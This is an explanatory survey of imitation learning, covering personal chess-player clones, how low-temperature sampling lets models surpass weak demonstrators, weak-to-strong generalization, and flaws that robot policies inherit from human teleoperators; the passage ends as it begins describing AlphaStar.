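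The clones' advantage in predicting their own players' blunders is direct evidence that they had learned personal errors. As in a swap test, the clones differed only in whose games they were trained on. Players make the same kinds of mistake again in new games, and each clone had learned which kinds to expect from its own player. A clone that had learned only its player's strengths would have had no advantage in predicting that player's blunders. Nor would any clone have had an advantage if the blunders were purely random, because a random slip in one game doesn't help predict the next.

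The clones identified players by more than the frequency and size of their mistakes. A simpler program given only the number of centipawns lost on each move identified at most 1.4% of players.

The 98.3% comparison figure includes opening moves, so some of the repeated mistakes may be unsound openings that a player habitually chooses. The test also shows that a clone predicts its player's mistakes better than other clones do, but not how many of those mistakes the clone would make in its own games.

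### Copying people from fewer games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to 20 games with a system called Maia4All. It builds on Maia-2, a later version that covers all skill levels in one network. Maia-2 represents each level by an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. Maia4All gives each person an embedding instead, in two stages:

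1. The researchers train the network on "prototype" players who have long records, spread evenly across skill levels. Each prototype gets an embedding, and the network learns how individuals differ.
2. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of theirs, and training on the player's own games then adjusts it while the rest of the network stays fixed.

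With 20 games per player, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Fine-tuning Maia-2 without the prototype stage reached only 51.9%. The matching network also identified players from about 20 games 89% of the time, choosing among 1,100 prototypes.

Much of the behavior of a clone made from only 20 games comes from other players. Before any training on the new player's games, borrowing from prototypes of similar players raised accuracy to 51.7%, from 50.1% for an embedding based only on the player's rating. Training on the 20 games added another 1.5 points. Such a clone may therefore make mistakes that similar players make but the person it represents does not.

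Other work has made models better at predicting the typical player's moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which uses the players' ratings, the current position and the seven before it. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves on a standard set of fast games, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. No model will come close to 100%, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out.

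### Elite players

Personalizing a model has improved its accuracy much less for grandmasters than for amateurs. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' early attempts with grandmasters did not produce the improvement they saw with amateurs. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted embeddings for 16 champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and left the rest of Maia-2 unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

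Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is too narrow a test of style, and they also compared the distribution of each champion's moves with the model's. On their scale, where 0 means identical, the embeddings reduced the difference from 0.159 to 0.141. Letting the model search ahead reduced it to 0.101, even though accuracy fell to 26.3%. They caution that the search may have smoothed the distribution without bringing the model closer to the champion's style.

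In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on ten grandmasters. They suggest that top players are hard to tell apart because they all command a broad range of strategies and often settle on the same accurate moves. If mistakes distinguish amateurs best, a clone has less to learn from players who make few of them. However, the methods also differ, since training could change the whole network for the amateurs' clones but only one embedding for the champions'.

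### Amadeus: pairing the clones

In *Amadeus* (September 2026), Hanna tested whether clones of elite chess players would behave like the real players when they played each other. He chose eight players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, which gave 28 pairs. Each clone learned only from its player's games against people outside the group, with all 1,609 games among the eight withheld. Hanna also trained the underlying network from scratch so that it could not have learned from those games either.

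Hanna personalized the network in two ways. The first learned an embedding for each player. The second adjusted the probabilities of the general network's five most probable moves to suit the player. Before pairing the clones, he checked them on other games by the same players. Under both methods, each player's own clone gave his moves higher probabilities than any of the other seven did. The differences were small. On average, personalization raised the probability of the move played by about 1% of its previous value.

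Each pair of clones then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared these games with the withheld ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The baseline was the general network playing both sides without personalization.

| | Distance in openings | Distance in results |
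|---|---|---|
| General network | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Embedding for each player | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Adjusted top five moves | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Both methods combined | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Adjusting the top five moves brought the openings closer to the real ones in 27 of the 28 pairs, but did not improve the match in wins, draws and losses. Embeddings improved that match slightly. Hanna tried combining the two methods only after seeing these findings, and the combination kept most of both gains.

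To check whether the gains depended on pairing each clone with its own player, he tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight clones to the eight names. For openings, the correct assignment gave the closest match, both when he adjusted the top five moves and when he combined the methods. The match with identity was weaker for results, where the correct assignment ranked 143rd with embeddings and 8,096th with adjusted moves.

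The clones carried some of their players' opening habits into games against opponents they had never trained on. How much is uncertain, because each pair had only 25 to 131 real games, and samples that small produce a sizable distance even when a model is perfect. Hanna estimated this distance at 0.38 for the general network's openings and 0.32 for the adjusted ones, so about half of the apparent improvement may arise because the adjusted openings are easier to match with a small sample. Unlike real players, the clones also could not resign or agree to a draw, which may have affected the results.

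Amadeus cannot show whether the clones would repeat their players' mistakes, because its rule for choosing moves deliberately suppressed bad ones. The general network had learned mostly from weaker players, and Hanna wanted the games to reach a realistic standard. At each turn, the program kept the five most probable moves and gave each a weight of

p × e^(−2c/100)

where p is the clone's probability for the move and c is how many centipawns worse it is than the best of the five, according to Stockfish. The program then picked a move at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose a clone gives 80% to the best move and 20% to a mistake that costs two pawns. The rule cuts the chance of the mistake from 20% to about 0.5%.

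The rule also made the clones harder to tell apart when Hanna tested it on games outside the withheld set, though some differences remained. This fits the finding about the 400 amateurs that mistakes help reveal who is playing.

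## Chess models that outplay everyone they learned from

The clones in Amadeus avoided blunders because Stockfish helped choose their moves. A model can outplay the people it imitates even without such help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three chess models only on games between fairly weak players, and two of the models became stronger than every player in their training data. The researchers call this transcendence. Like the equations that were more accurate than the psychologists they copied, these models did better because they left out some of the mistakes of the people they imitated.

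### Training only on weak players

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played on Lichess in 2023. For each model, they set a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500 and excluded games with any player rated above it. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with 50 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They learned by behavioral cloning, predicting the written record of a game one character at a time. They had no access to a board or the rules of chess. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

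Chess ratings predict results. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should achieve an average score of

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and 500 points gives 95%. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Ratings are only comparable if they come from the same pool of players. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each new model then played 100 games against each level. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on games between players rated 1800 or higher, and it reached 1837 against Stockfish. But that rating is based on Stockfish's own strength settings, which don't correspond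 to Lichess ratings, so it doesn't show whether the model became stronger than the players it learned from.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move. By the formula above, a 1500 player should score about 95% against a 1000 player. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

None of the models beat their caps when they picked moves at random in proportion to the probabilities they had learned. This helps rule out other explanations, such as speed. A program can move almost instantly, while people lose many games by running out of time (about a quarter of blitz games on Lichess end that way, according to Badanin). But the models had that advantage whichever way they picked their moves.

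### What temperature does

Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly a program favors a model's most probable options. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i, then at temperature T the program picks that option with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the options. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give this standard formula in an equivalent form. (The proofs by Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different one with the same limit.) At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier options, and as T approaches 0 the program picks the likeliest option every time.

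The table shows how often an ideal copy would play the right move in two invented positions. In the first, 40% of players find the right move and the others split evenly among six mistakes. In the second, all the training games come from one player, who makes the same tempting mistake 55% of the time and otherwise finds the right move.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
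| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature helps when the right move is more common than any single mistake, even if most players miss it. This is why the copy ends up right every time in the first position, which most players get wrong. In the second position, a single mistake is more common than the right move, so the copy ends up wrong every time, although the player it learned from was right almost half the time. The second column would look the same if the copy had learned from thousands of players tempted by the same wrong move.

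### Why copying alone can't beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy at temperature 1 cannot surpass its best demonstrator. Suppose there are k players, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. An ideal copy learns the average of these probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Let R be the average value of the moves that a player chooses. Because R weights each move by its probability, averaging the players' probabilities also averages their values of R:

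R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The proof assumes unlimited data and players who are all equally likely to face any given position.

At a temperature near 0, the copy instead plays the move with the highest average probability across the players. In effect, the players vote on each move. Zhang and colleagues show that at a low enough temperature the copy beats the best player whenever this vote does, and they prove that the vote beats the best player in two simple cases.

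In the first case, a single erratic player picks at random among all N legal moves with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. The best move then has a total probability of 1 − ρ + ρ/N, and every other move has ρ/N, so the best move is the most likely for any ρ below 1. With 30 legal moves and random play 90% of the time, its probability is 13%, against 3% for each alternative. A model that imitates this player would therefore play perfectly when sampled at very low temperature.

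The second case has several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one type of position and randomly in all others. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the percentages are the same as in the first case. One specialist plays the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move is chosen 13% of the time and each of the others 3%.

Real players favor particular mistakes, as the personal clones of Lichess players showed. But these habits do little harm in a vote if they differ from player to player. Suppose two players each find the right move 45% of the time and each makes a different mistake the other 55%. At low temperature, a copy of either player would always make that player's mistake, but a copy of both would always play the right move, because averaging the two players gives the right move a probability of 45% and each mistake only 27.5%.

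The actual models only approximate such a vote. Because they write a move one character at a time, a low temperature favors the most likely first character rather than the most likely whole move. If three knight moves have a probability of 15% each and one queen move has 40%, the model will write the N for a knight. Also, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so there are no other players' moves to count. The network has to infer from similar positions what other players would have done.

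### Where the improvement came from

To find out how low temperature helped, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games between the model capped at 1000 and the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For every position, they compared the move the model played at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves it might have played at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

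Lowering the temperature raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. It made little difference in most positions, but in a few it added more than five percentage points. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way. The model also played Stockfish's first choice more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. It still made many mistakes, and some of them are probably ones that most of the players it learned from made too.

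### Does the vote need diverse mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues think that the model capped at 1500 failed because its players' moves weren't varied enough. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. If so, 1500 players share more of their mistakes than 1000 players do, and a vote won't remove shared mistakes.

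To check, the researchers measured how much players disagreed in common positions. They divided the entropy of the moves played in each position by its highest possible value, so 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means every legal move was equally common. On average, players disagreed most in the games capped at a rating of 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because there were only three models and few middlegame positions come up often enough to measure. Entropy also measures how much players disagree, not whether the right move is the most common one. None of the three models got far above 1500, and a simpler explanation may be that this is the limit for a small network that plays without being shown the board. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help test this. If it still stalled near 1500,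 the players' lack of diversity would not be the reason.

Simulations provide better evidence, because researchers can control who makes which mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places. They then created simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. The researchers trained a small language model on text by these experts.

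Even when each expert was right on only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. About 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model was right only about as often as a single expert. Accuracy at low temperature depended on having enough experts, because the false beliefs of a small group are less widely spread.

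### Other ways to surpass the sources

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. A model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both write nine-tenths of their answers about their own field, nine-tenths of the legal answers come from the lawyer. A model that simply imitates both, even at a temperature of 1, would be right 84% of the time in each field (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). This doesn't contradict the proof about averages, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question.

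In their simulation, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and made experts more likely to write about topics they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

A model can also combine facts from different experts. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where the founder was born. After training on many two-step facts that individual experts knew, a model answered 34% of the two-step questions that none of them could have answered, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When allowed to write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60%. The experts in this test made no mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when a model combines one person's knowledge with another's error.

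### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading comprehension test with short answers. The benefit is less dependable for other tasks. Zenn and Geiping compared eight ways of choosing a language model's output on six benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. Settings that produced more probable answers did not reliably produce more correct ones.

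For longer answers, low temperature is a poor substitute for a vote, because picking the likeliest word at every step doesn't necessarily lead to the most common conclusion. A more direct way to hold a vote is to have the model answer the same question several times and then choose the most frequent result. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that when the four models it covers got competition mathematics problems wrong, their answers scattered across many values, which helps the correct answer win the vote.

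Low temperature can also make a model's own learning errors worse. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a model that learned to find its way through a small network of paths. At the starting point, its teacher took the right path half the time and one of four wrong paths otherwise. Since the right path was the teacher's most common choice, an ideal copy would have taken it every time at a temperature of 0. The trained model succeeded only 15.0% of the time at that temperature and 79.8% of the time at a temperature of 1. It had learned the teacher's probabilities imperfectly. Each time it returned to the start, it tended to favor the same path as before, and some randomness let it escape this repetition.

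### Strong models with weak teachers

Voting removes mistakes by combining many sources. Research on weak-to-strong training tests whether a capable model can learn from a single, less capable teacher without adopting its mistakes. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers to a task, then used it to label new examples, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels and calculated

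performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher. On a set of language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher.

The students did copy some mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if they repeated some of its errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

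How much a student improved depended on the kind of mistakes the teacher made. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but barely improved when they could easily reproduce the teacher's reasoning, errors included. In an extreme version, the researchers added the teacher's answer to the text of every question, and the students recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The researchers warn that superhuman models may be very good at imitating people, which would make this a bigger problem than their main experiments suggest.

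*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why students improve at all: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can also learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and rely on its own pretraining for the harder parts.

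Training can use what the student already knows by rewarding it for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the largest student and smallest teacher, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications to weak-to-strong training, and only a similar reward for confidence showed tentative signs of helping consistently.

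This approach depends on the student not already sharing the teacher's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 language models, they found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so these gains may become harder to achieve.

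More labels won't necessarily fix a systematic bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers trained on data in which some group was rare, such as cows photographed away from pastures. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always surpasses its teacher if that group is equally rare in the examples the teacher labels. If the group is more or less common there, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about improved results.

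Comparing several teachers won't reveal the mistakes they share either, as Li and Cai prove for a simple class of students in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026). *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise without access to the correct answers, but it treats mistakes as random guesses, so it isn't designed to catch a shared misconception.

A limited number of correct answers can help filter out a teacher's mistakes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network that predicts, from a teacher's internal activity, whether its answer is right. They then applied the network to other sets of questions and kept only the labels it rated as likely to be right. With a teacher that was right 52.6% of the time, their largest student scored 87.1% on general knowledge questions, about the same as with correct labels (87.0%). It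 scored 86.0% with randomly chosen labels from the same teacher and 85.1% with labels on which two weak teachers agreed. Selecting for agreement helped students in another model family, but consistently less than the trained filter did.

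## Robots and cars trained on human operators

A chess record contains only the player's moves. A recording of someone steering a robot arm also contains the speed of each movement, the shake in the operator's hand and the operator's pauses to think. Behavioral cloning trains the model to reproduce all of this.

### How operators record demonstrations

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation. A person controls the robot through some device while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands, typically 10 to 50 times a second. The device may be a mouse that also tilts and lifts, a virtual reality controller, or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. Roboticists call the model trained on these recordings a policy.

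Some flaws in the recordings come from the device operators use. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that people struggle to hold an exact angle while moving something sideways and can't easily turn a wrist through several full revolutions, though a robot can do both easily. *MoMaGen* (2025) reports that operators working in a simulator have trouble judging depth, so they often hesitate just before a grasp, with the gripper almost still.

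Other flaws come from the operator. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) notes that differences in operators' pace, style and skill skew the training data toward frequent movements of little value. Slow operators also tend to have more influence on the model, because standard training averages over recorded steps, and someone who takes twice as long over a task records twice as many.

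### Skilled and unskilled operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), known as the robomimic study, is the best-known comparison of operators. Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations of each of several simulated tasks. The researchers rated two people as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse" based on their experience, and trained separate policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations of a task. One kind of policy used only the current state of the scene, and the other also had a memory of recent steps. The table shows their success rates at moving a can between bins and fitting a square nut over a rod.

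| Operators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Okay | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Worse | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |

This is close to a swap test, but each group had only two people, so the results are better evidence about these six operators than about experience in general. Success rates also don't show which habits the policies picked up. Still, adding memory nearly eliminated the gap on the easier task, so the effect of an operator's clumsiness depends partly on the kind of policy.

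In another test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one tossing it out of the bin. A policy that copied the operator perfectly would succeed half the time. Policies without memory succeeded 64% of the time, and policies with memory 70%. Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best result from each training run, which inflates these scores.

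Novices' demonstrations are less useful than experts' even after failed attempts are discarded. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had 18 novices and four experts put a simulated mug in a box, and trained each policy on 100 successful attempts. Policies trained on the experts' data placed the mug within 400 steps 62% of the time, compared with 46% to 54% for policies trained on data from three groups of novices, each of which saw the robot's hand drawn differently. A test on a real robot, with only ten trials per policy, showed no clear advantage for the experts' data.

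The ranking of the novice groups depended on the policy's input. One group saw markers in place of the hand, with the thumb and index finger highlighted. Their demonstrations produced the worst of the three novice policies when the input was a 3D scan of the scene, and the best when it was the positions of the markers. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that demonstrations can be consistent given the cues an operator uses but appear inconsistent when the policy's input lacks those cues.

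Throwing out the worst demonstrations often helps. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) asked five residents of a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each person recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune a general-purpose robot model. The five resulting policies succeeded 15% of the time on average. After the researchers dropped the 40% of demonstrations with the jerkiest motion, the average rose to 38%, and all five policies improved.

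A filter that removes jerky demonstrations will miss a mistake that someone makes smoothly. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that carries an object to a target. Bedi added defects to 40% of otherwise perfect demonstrations. In one version, most of the defects were shaky movements or recordings that ended early. In the other, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object.

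| Defect | All demonstrations | Best filter | Only clean demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking, early endings and similar | 55% | 71% | 72% |
| Dropping the object | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The best filter recovered nearly all of the lost success in the first case and less than half in the second. Keeping the smoothest demonstrations slightly reduced success in the second case (27%), but this could be chance because Bedi trained each policy only three times.

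He explains that random wobble averages out, as it did in Goldberg's equations, but a repeated wrong action doesn't. The drop did damage even though most demonstrations didn't include it. A chess model that always plays its most probable move can avoid a mistake that only a minority of players make, but a policy that averages numerical commands will output a command between holding the object and letting go.

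### Small errors that compound

A policy trained on flawless demonstrations can still perform badly because of compounding error. If it moves a robot's arm slightly wrong, the next scene differs slightly from anything in the recordings. Its next action is then likely to be a little worse, which takes it further from the recorded situations.

The standard argument shows how quickly the damage can grow. Suppose a task takes T steps, and that in situations the demonstrations cover, the policy makes a mistake with a probability of at most ε per step. In the worst case, a single mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covers and it never finds its way back. A mistake at the first step then spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

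εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

At one mistake per thousand steps, that comes to 125 spoiled steps in a 500-step task. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would spoil half a step on average. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the first figure but doubles the second.

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* proves a related bound on how much the situations a policy encounters can differ from those its demonstrator encountered. The bound weights the mismatch between policy and demonstrator at each step by the number of steps remaining, so early errors matter most.

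Skilled operators may make this problem worse, because they rarely go off course and so rarely show how to get back. That could be one reason poor demonstrations sometimes help. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators', success at fitting the nut rose from 66% to 73% for policies with memory but fell from 59% to 47% for policies without it. The rise may also come from having twice as much data.

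The usual remedy is a method from 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations, add the answers to the data and retrain.
4. Repeat.

The policy now learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. If the expert can always recover within a few steps and the policy learns to do the same, the expected damage grows in proportion to T instead of T².

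The original method switches control at random between the expert and the robot. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* describes this as unnatural for people and a source of noisier control. Later versions let a person watch and take over when necessary. In *I3L* (2026), three operators of varying experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. Over three rounds of 25 attempts each, the operators' cumulative shares of time in control fell from 16% to 12%, from 35% to 20% and from 16% to 15%. People also react late, so the robot's first wrong actions go uncorrected. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) adapts the method to such delays.

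DAgger does not correct the expert's systematic errors. An expert who habitually grips mugs too near the rim will recommend the same grip in every new situation.

### Plans that the policy can't see

The argument about compounding error assumes that the right action depends only on the current scene. But people usually follow a plan. An operator who plans to pick up a mug by its handle moves differently from one who plans to grip the rim, even when the robot's arm is in the same place. A policy that makes a new choice at every step can start one plan and then switch to the other.

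Park and Levine (2026) argue in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that human demonstrations differ in three ways from those that programs usually generate. Human movements depend on what came before, stay within narrow paths instead of scattering randomly around them, and vary in strategy, such as how a person grasps an object. The researchers wrote programs that imitate these properties, including occasional mistakes and recoveries, and used them to produce unlimited training data for simulated robots.

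Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with endless fresh data, while those that chose 25 actions at once and carried them out before looking again did well. Making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to compound, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that chose every action separately, based on the scene from up to nine steps earlier, also performed strongly. When Park and Levine changed their program to make a new plan at every step, the advantage of choosing actions in batches shrank but did not disappear. Both compounding error and hidden plans therefore seem to contribute to the failures.

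They also found that policies kept improving after they had begun to overfit, possibly because a policy that closely follows the most similar recorded movement stays in familiar situations. If so, robots may need the kind of training that is most likely to preserve one operator's quirks, since a policy that follows a single recording doesn't average across recordings. This remains a guess, because the training data came from programs rather than people.

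### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the right action, a problem known as causal confusion. The classic example is a car trained to imitate human drivers that stops at a red light and never starts again.

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a light while the car records ten images a second. In 299 of the 300 images, the driver's next action is to stay put. A model that learns "if the car is standing still, don't accelerate" will predict the driver's action correctly 99.7% of the time without using the color of the light. When this model drives, it will stop at the first red light and stay there because the car is standing still, even though every driver in the data drove away when the light turned green.

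More recordings of the same kind won't help, because in them, too, a stopped car tends to stay stopped. DAgger can help, because the expert will repeatedly see the car stopped at a green light and say "go", until being stopped no longer predicts staying stopped.

Robots may make the same mistake when their recent history is included in the input. Park and Levine gave some policies the last 25 states of the scene, which should have helped them work out the current plan. These policies predicted the demonstrations better but performed worse. They may have learned to repeat their previous action, which is usually close to the right one. Or the extra inputs may have given them more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

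In the robomimic experiments, memory helped, but adding readings of the arm's speed and joints cut success rates by 49% to 88% in policies that received exact object positions. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policies overfitted to information they didn't need.

### Hesitation

Robots trained on human demonstrations can turn an operator's short pause into a permanent one. Suppose an operator stops for one second before a difficult grasp, and the robot records 50 steps a second. The scene looks the same throughout, and in 49 of the 50 steps the next action is to keep still. A policy without memory would pause for about a second on average, as the operator did, if it picked actions in proportion to their frequency, but it would never move again if it always picked the most frequent action.

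*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied such pauses in nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, each with several hundred human demonstrations. The policies idled in 84.9% of their failed attempts, often just before a delicate movement. Their actions varied much less while they idled, so they were repeating the same tiny movement rather than switching between options.

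The obvious solution is to delete the pauses. The *MoMaGen* researchers remove any stretch in which the robot's joints barely move over five steps. When Chen and colleagues filtered out small movements and had the robot carry out more actions before looking again, only 3.5% of failures included idling. But success rates often fell, even after extensive tuning. People make small movements where a task demands precision, so the filter probably removed some of the operators' skill along with their hesitation. (Redundant clicks in StarCraft recordings raise a similar question about what is safe to delete.)

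It worked better to leave the data unchanged and nudge the robot's arms back toward their starting position whenever the robot got stuck. This raised the success rate in the simulated tasks by 4.4 percentage points on average.

A robot can idle without having copied a person's hesitation. Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot hand that had learned to insert a connector from a million simulated demonstrations. Another AI system produced the demonstrations, and none of them contained pauses. The hand still idled in 90% of its failures, perhaps because the real world looked different from the simulation.

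### Caution

Operators also work slowly throughout a task, partly because teleoperation is awkward and partly to avoid mistakes. Policies copy much of this slowness. In *EgoSpeedUp*, Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026) recorded people straightening a rope and moving a small tower of blocks with their own hands, then sped up each phase of the robot demonstrations to match the human pace. They tested each policy 20 times per task.

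| Training data | Rope: time | Rope: success | Blocks: time | Blocks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 14.8 s | 60% | 14.5 s | 55% |
| Matched to human hands | 5.6 s | 80% | 12.9 s | 85% |
| Four times faster throughout | 5.9 s | 55% | 4.9 s | 25% |

Most of the operators' caution was unnecessary with the rope, since a quick swing helps to straighten it, but much of it was justified with the blocks. Running the robot four times faster throughout saved the most time but made it fail much more often.

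Speeding up a finished policy is not enough, either. In *Flash ALOHA* (2026), robots that had learned from slow demonstrations performed much worse when researchers doubled the rate at which the robots carried out actions. Their movements became jumpy, and they often skipped critical steps.

Choosing faster demonstrations doesn't reliably produce a faster robot. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy only on the fastest recordings in a large collection. Those recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the collection as a whole, but the policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. This may be because the policy started from a model already trained on the full collection and kept the slower operators' pace from that earlier training.

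In a separate test with a real robot stacking cups, a policy trained on only the quickest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts. When Moon and colleagues instead kept all the demonstrations and changed their timing to match faster people's movements, the policy succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts and took 3.5 seconds. The default policy succeeded just as often but took 6.0 seconds.

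## StarCraft and Diplomacy agents trained on human games

Behavioral cloning doesn't show whether an operator's caution was useful. Games provide this information because each one ends in a win or a loss. Developers often train a game-playing program on human games first, then have it practice, using reinforcement learning to make the choices that lead to wins more likely. If a human habit loses games, practice should remove it. Two systems trained this way are AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy.

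### AlphaStar's two stages

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how it learned.

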